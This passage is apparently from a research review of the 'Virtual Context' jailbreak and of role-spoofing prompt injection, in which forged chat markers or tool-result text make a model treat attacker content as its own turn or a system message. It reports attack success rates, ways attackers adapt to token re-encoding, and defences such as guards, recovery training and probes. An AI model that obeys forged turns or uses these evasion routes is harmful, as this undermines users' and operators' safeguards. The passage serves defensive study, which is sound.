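In *MetaBreak*, Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) ran Virtual Context as a standalone attack on four newer open models. They read a sample of the replies and counted how often the model carried on from the attacker's opening. Zhou and colleagues' hypothesis predicts that a model should do this, but they did not count how often it happened.

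They used SORRY-Bench, which has 10 unsafe requests on each of 44 topics. Its judge model counts a reply as a success only if the content would help with the request, which is stricter than the 2024 paper's method of checking for listed refusal phrases. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for plain requests, for Virtual Context and for the version of ChatBug that adds a marker and an affirmative opening after the request.

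| Model | Plain request | Virtual Context | ChatBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 31.6% | 29.8% | 30.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 32.3% | 31.1% | 37.7% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 10.2% | 19.3% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4-14B | 37.7% | 58.6% | 37.7% |
| Average | 28.0% | 34.7% | 29.0% |

Virtual Context gained 6.7 points on average, compared with more than 50 in 2024. The differences on Llama-3.3 and Qwen-2.5 are small enough to be due to chance, so the attack clearly helped only on Gemma-2 and Phi-4.

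Zhu and colleagues describe Virtual Context as it appears in the 2024 paper's example prompt, which disguises the text and asks the model to restore it. ChatBug uses the same ingredients in ordinary spelling, so its column is close to a control that the 2024 paper lacked. ChatBug gained nothing on Gemma-2 or Phi-4. The disguise therefore probably contributed more to Virtual Context's gains than the typed marker did, possibly because a model that restores the text writes the opening itself.

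For each model, the researchers read the replies to 44 randomly chosen requests and sorted them by how far the attack had got.

| Model | Refused or did not restore the text | Restored it but did not continue the opening | Continued the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 11.4% | 88.6% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 90.9% | 0% | 9.1% |
| Gemma-2 | 81.8% | 18.2% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 20.5% | 31.8% | 50.0% |

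The Phi-4 figures add up to slightly more than 100%, so the researchers probably counted one reply twice. Phi-4 was the only model that often continued the opening, and Virtual Context gained most on it, which fits the 2024 hypothesis. The gain on Gemma-2 needs another explanation, since none of its sampled replies continued the opening.

Zhu and colleagues blame the markers that the server adds, which leave the model with two assistant turns in a row. Their own attack, designed to cope with these markers, averaged 62.0%. Their diagnosis fits Llama-3.3 well, because it usually restored the text and then ignored the opening. It explains less about Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, where most attempts failed at an earlier stage.

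The retest is limited evidence because Zhu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so a poor result for Virtual Context suited them. They also tested Virtual Context only on its own. The 2024 paper mainly used it as an addition to other jailbreaks, and there seems to be no published retest of that use.

The choice of requests may have hidden part of the effect. SORRY-Bench includes topics on which many models comply anyway. Llama-3.3, for example, answered 80% of the plain requests about ethical belief and all of those about religion. Compared with the other attacks, Virtual Context did especially badly on ethical belief, so the disguise may have stopped the models from answering some requests that they would otherwise have answered. Errors by the judge model, however, overstated the effect. When the researchers checked 25 replies that it had counted as successes for Virtual Context,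 six were not. They reported no such check for plain requests, so readers cannot correct the comparison.

### Does the reserved token matter, or its spelling?

When Zhu and colleagues replaced the special tokens in their own attack with random ordinary ones, its attack success rate fell from 62.0% to 28.6%, about the rate for plain requests. The special tokens clearly mattered, but the swap changed both the token and its spelling, so the test can't show how much each contributed.

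In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injection, in which text from an outside source carries instructions meant for the model. Their target was an AI agent, a model that uses software tools. The attacker controlled the text that one tool returned and put forged markers in it, so that the tool's output seemed to end and a system message seemed to begin. The researchers kept every character the same and changed only whether the model received each forged marker as one reserved token or as several ordinary ones.

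Splitting the markers also lengthened the prompt by 7 to 33 tokens. To rule out an effect of length, the researchers built a control that kept the reserved tokens and added the same number of tokens elsewhere. They measured

Δ = ASR(reserved tokens, matched length) − ASR(ordinary tokens)

The table shows results for 400 cases in which the attacker wanted the agent to use a tool harmfully. The last column gives the results for the same instruction with role labels written in plain words instead of markers.

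| Model | Reserved tokens, matched length | Ordinary tokens | Plain-word labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |

Across harmful tool use and a second set of cases about stealing data, Δ was between 39 and 66 points on the first three models. On Qwen3-8B, Δ was 8 points for harmful tool use and close to zero for stealing data. Qwen3-8B reasons in writing before it acts, and it apparently recognized the forged turn from its spelling. When the researchers suppressed this reasoning, the ASR with ordinary tokens fell to 35.8% and Δ grew to 50 points.

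Zhan and colleagues also looked for the source of the effect inside the model. Each token enters a model as a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. On Llama-3.1, they replaced the vector at each forged marker with that of an unrelated reserved token, and the attack still succeeded 96.1% of the time. When they instead used the average of the vectors for the ordinary tokens that spell out the marker, it succeeded only 58.4% of the time. They also compared three base models with their chat-trained versions, and each chat version responded more strongly to reserved markers than its base model did. They attribute this to chat training, where reserved markers appear only at real message boundaries, so models learn to treat them as a sign that a new turn has begun.

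A model can also mistake the speaker when there is no marker. In an experiment closer to Virtual Context, Ye and colleagues placed invented reasoning, written in the target model's style, inside the user's message. Six OpenAI models, including GPT-5, had answered at most 4% of 313 harmful requests when the requests were sent plainly. With the forged reasoning, the ASR averaged about 60%, ranging from 17% to over 80%. The average fell to 10% when the reasoning was reworded to remove the model's style but keep the argument. An opening as short as "Sure, here is" has little style to imitate, so Virtual Context probably depends more on its marker than this attack would if it used one.

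Imitation markers in plain text can also work on newer models. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) placed forged user messages in tool results and compared them with real user requests. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of a set of malicious tasks when the user asked and 29.7% when the request was forged. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 49.8% and 47.8%. The gap was larger for Claude Sonnet 5, at 65.5% and 43.2%. In a simpler test with everyday tasks, such as managing email, the forged messages succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 72.5%. The attacker could insert any text into the tool results, but some real tools would filter it.

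These results seem to conflict with the large drop that Zhan and colleagues measured. One likely reason is that Edelman and colleagues combined imitation markers with text that sounded like a user, so both cues suggested the same role. Frontier models may also recognize a marker from its spelling, as Qwen3-8B apparently did.

Both studies of markers concern forged turns in tool results, not a forged reply in a user's message, and their success rates probably overstate what Virtual Context could achieve. A model would expect the server's marker for the assistant's turn after a forged user message, but after a forged reply that marker creates the odd double turn that Zhu and colleagues described. A forged user message also carries the authority of someone the model is supposed to obey, while Virtual Context has to overcome the model's training to refuse.

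### Re-encoding or removing the marker

A server can stop Virtual Context at its first step by encoding everything a user types as ordinary text, so that a typed marker never becomes a reserved token. The drop of 39 to 66 points is the best evidence that this helps, although it was measured on tool results. Hugging Face's tokenizers offer this option, but servers don't always use it. Zhan and colleagues report that vLLM, a common program for running models, passes markers in tool results to the model as reserved tokens. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues found that the chat services Poe and HuggingChat did not remove special tokens from messages to an open Llama model.

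The option also covers only tokens declared special in a model's configuration. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which had 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these configurations, used by 255 of the models, the option missed tokens that mark tool calls or tool results. On the tested models that have such tokens, forgeries built only from those tokens still scored 9 to 20 points higher than the same text in ordinary encoding.

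That gap is serious for agents but matters less for Virtual Context, which imitates the boundary between user and assistant. A bigger problem is that re-encoding does nothing against plain-text markers, which all three open models in the 2024 tests used.

Attackers can also adapt to re-encoding. Zhan and colleagues tried more than 100 alternative spellings of the markers on each model, and the best came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the undefended attack. Zhu and colleagues found that an attacker with access to an open model's files could also evade a defence that removes special tokens from user messages altogether.

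### Guard models

A guard model can reject a message before the target model sees it. Zhu and colleagues tested three guards on the users' messages. LlamaGuard flagged 84.5% of Virtual Context prompts, compared with 77.3% of the same requests sent plainly. The rates were 99.9% and 99.8% for PromptGuard, and 64.0% and 50.0% for ShieldGemma, so Virtual Context made harmful requests slightly easier to catch.

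With LlamaGuard in place, Virtual Context's average ASR fell from 34.7% to 8.2%. The paper gives 17.8% for PromptGuard and 0% for ShieldGemma, but these two figures are probably swapped, since PromptGuard stopped 99.9% of prompts and so could not have let 17.8% succeed. The researchers did not report how often the guards flagged harmless messages, and PromptGuard would be of little use if it also rejected many of those.

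Guards might do worse against Virtual Context combined with another jailbreak. When Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the requests as persuasive arguments, LlamaGuard flagged 19.5% of them and ShieldGemma 8.4%. However, Virtual Context's opening repeats the request, which could help a guard detect such a prompt.

### Training models to recover

Training can target the last step, in which an affirmative opening leads the model to comply. The recovery training that Qi and colleagues tested in 2024 stopped nearly all prefill attacks on one Llama-2 model. It also reduced GCG's ASR on AdvBench requests from 65.6% to 19.0%. *INSEP* (November 2026) includes a similar method, which trains a model to refuse after any of 86 affirmative openings, and tests the model on openings not used in training.

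Neither study tested Virtual Context, but recovery training probably gives some protection against it. If the model mistakes the attacker's opening for its own words, it is in roughly the situation this training prepares it for. If it doesn't, it starts a fresh reply, where ordinary safety training is strongest. Recovery training has not solved the problem in practice, though, since Struppek and colleagues found every open-weight model they tested in 2026 vulnerable to prefilling.

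Training a model to identify the speaker correctly may be harder. Edelman and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3.5-27B to resist either misleading content or fake markers. Each version did very well on new examples of the kind it had trained on. But training on fake markers gave no protection against misleading content, and training on misleading content gave none against imitations of Qwen's own markers. A provider would therefore have to train the model on user messages that contain forged replies, and even then a new kind of forgery might work.

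### Probes that detect a mistaken speaker

The server always has a record of who sent each message, so it can compare that with whom the model seems to attribute it to. A probe could detect Virtual Context when the model treats the user's text as its own, before the model replies.

Ye and colleagues used probes to measure such a mistake. The probes gave forged reasoning in user messages an average 79% probability of being the model's own, compared with 68% for the model's actual reasoning. The attack succeeded 9% of the time where this probability was lowest and 90% where it was highest. Ye and colleagues left open whether probes could work as a practical detector.

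Edelman and colleagues built a detector for forged tool results. They first tried asking the model who had sent each passage, but an attacker could defeat this by including instructions on how to answer. They then trained probes on artificial conversations made of random tokens, so the probes had to rely on structure instead of style. The probes separated clean tool results from forged ones almost perfectly and did better than classifiers trained on actual injections, at false-alarm rates of up to 1%.

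Nobody seems to have tested these probes on Virtual Context. User messages may also be harder to classify, because people often paste in a chatbot's earlier answer and ask for changes. Such text can sound like the assistant without being an attack, so a provider would need to test a detector on it before relying on the 1% figure.

### Refusing prefilled replies

Some providers once openly let customers write the start of a model's reply. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended this for controlling the format of answers. Anthropic has since withdrawn the feature from several models. A Databricks customer, cormierjohn, in *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, posted an error from Claude Opus 4.7 stating that the conversation must end with a user message. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that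 prefilling can also cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. Zhu and colleagues say that most large commercial platforms have dropped the older interface that accepted a whole prompt as one string.

These changes block true prefill attacks through the provider's interface, but they don't directly block Virtual Context. Its forged reply sits inside the user's message, so the conversation still ends with a user message and passes the check.
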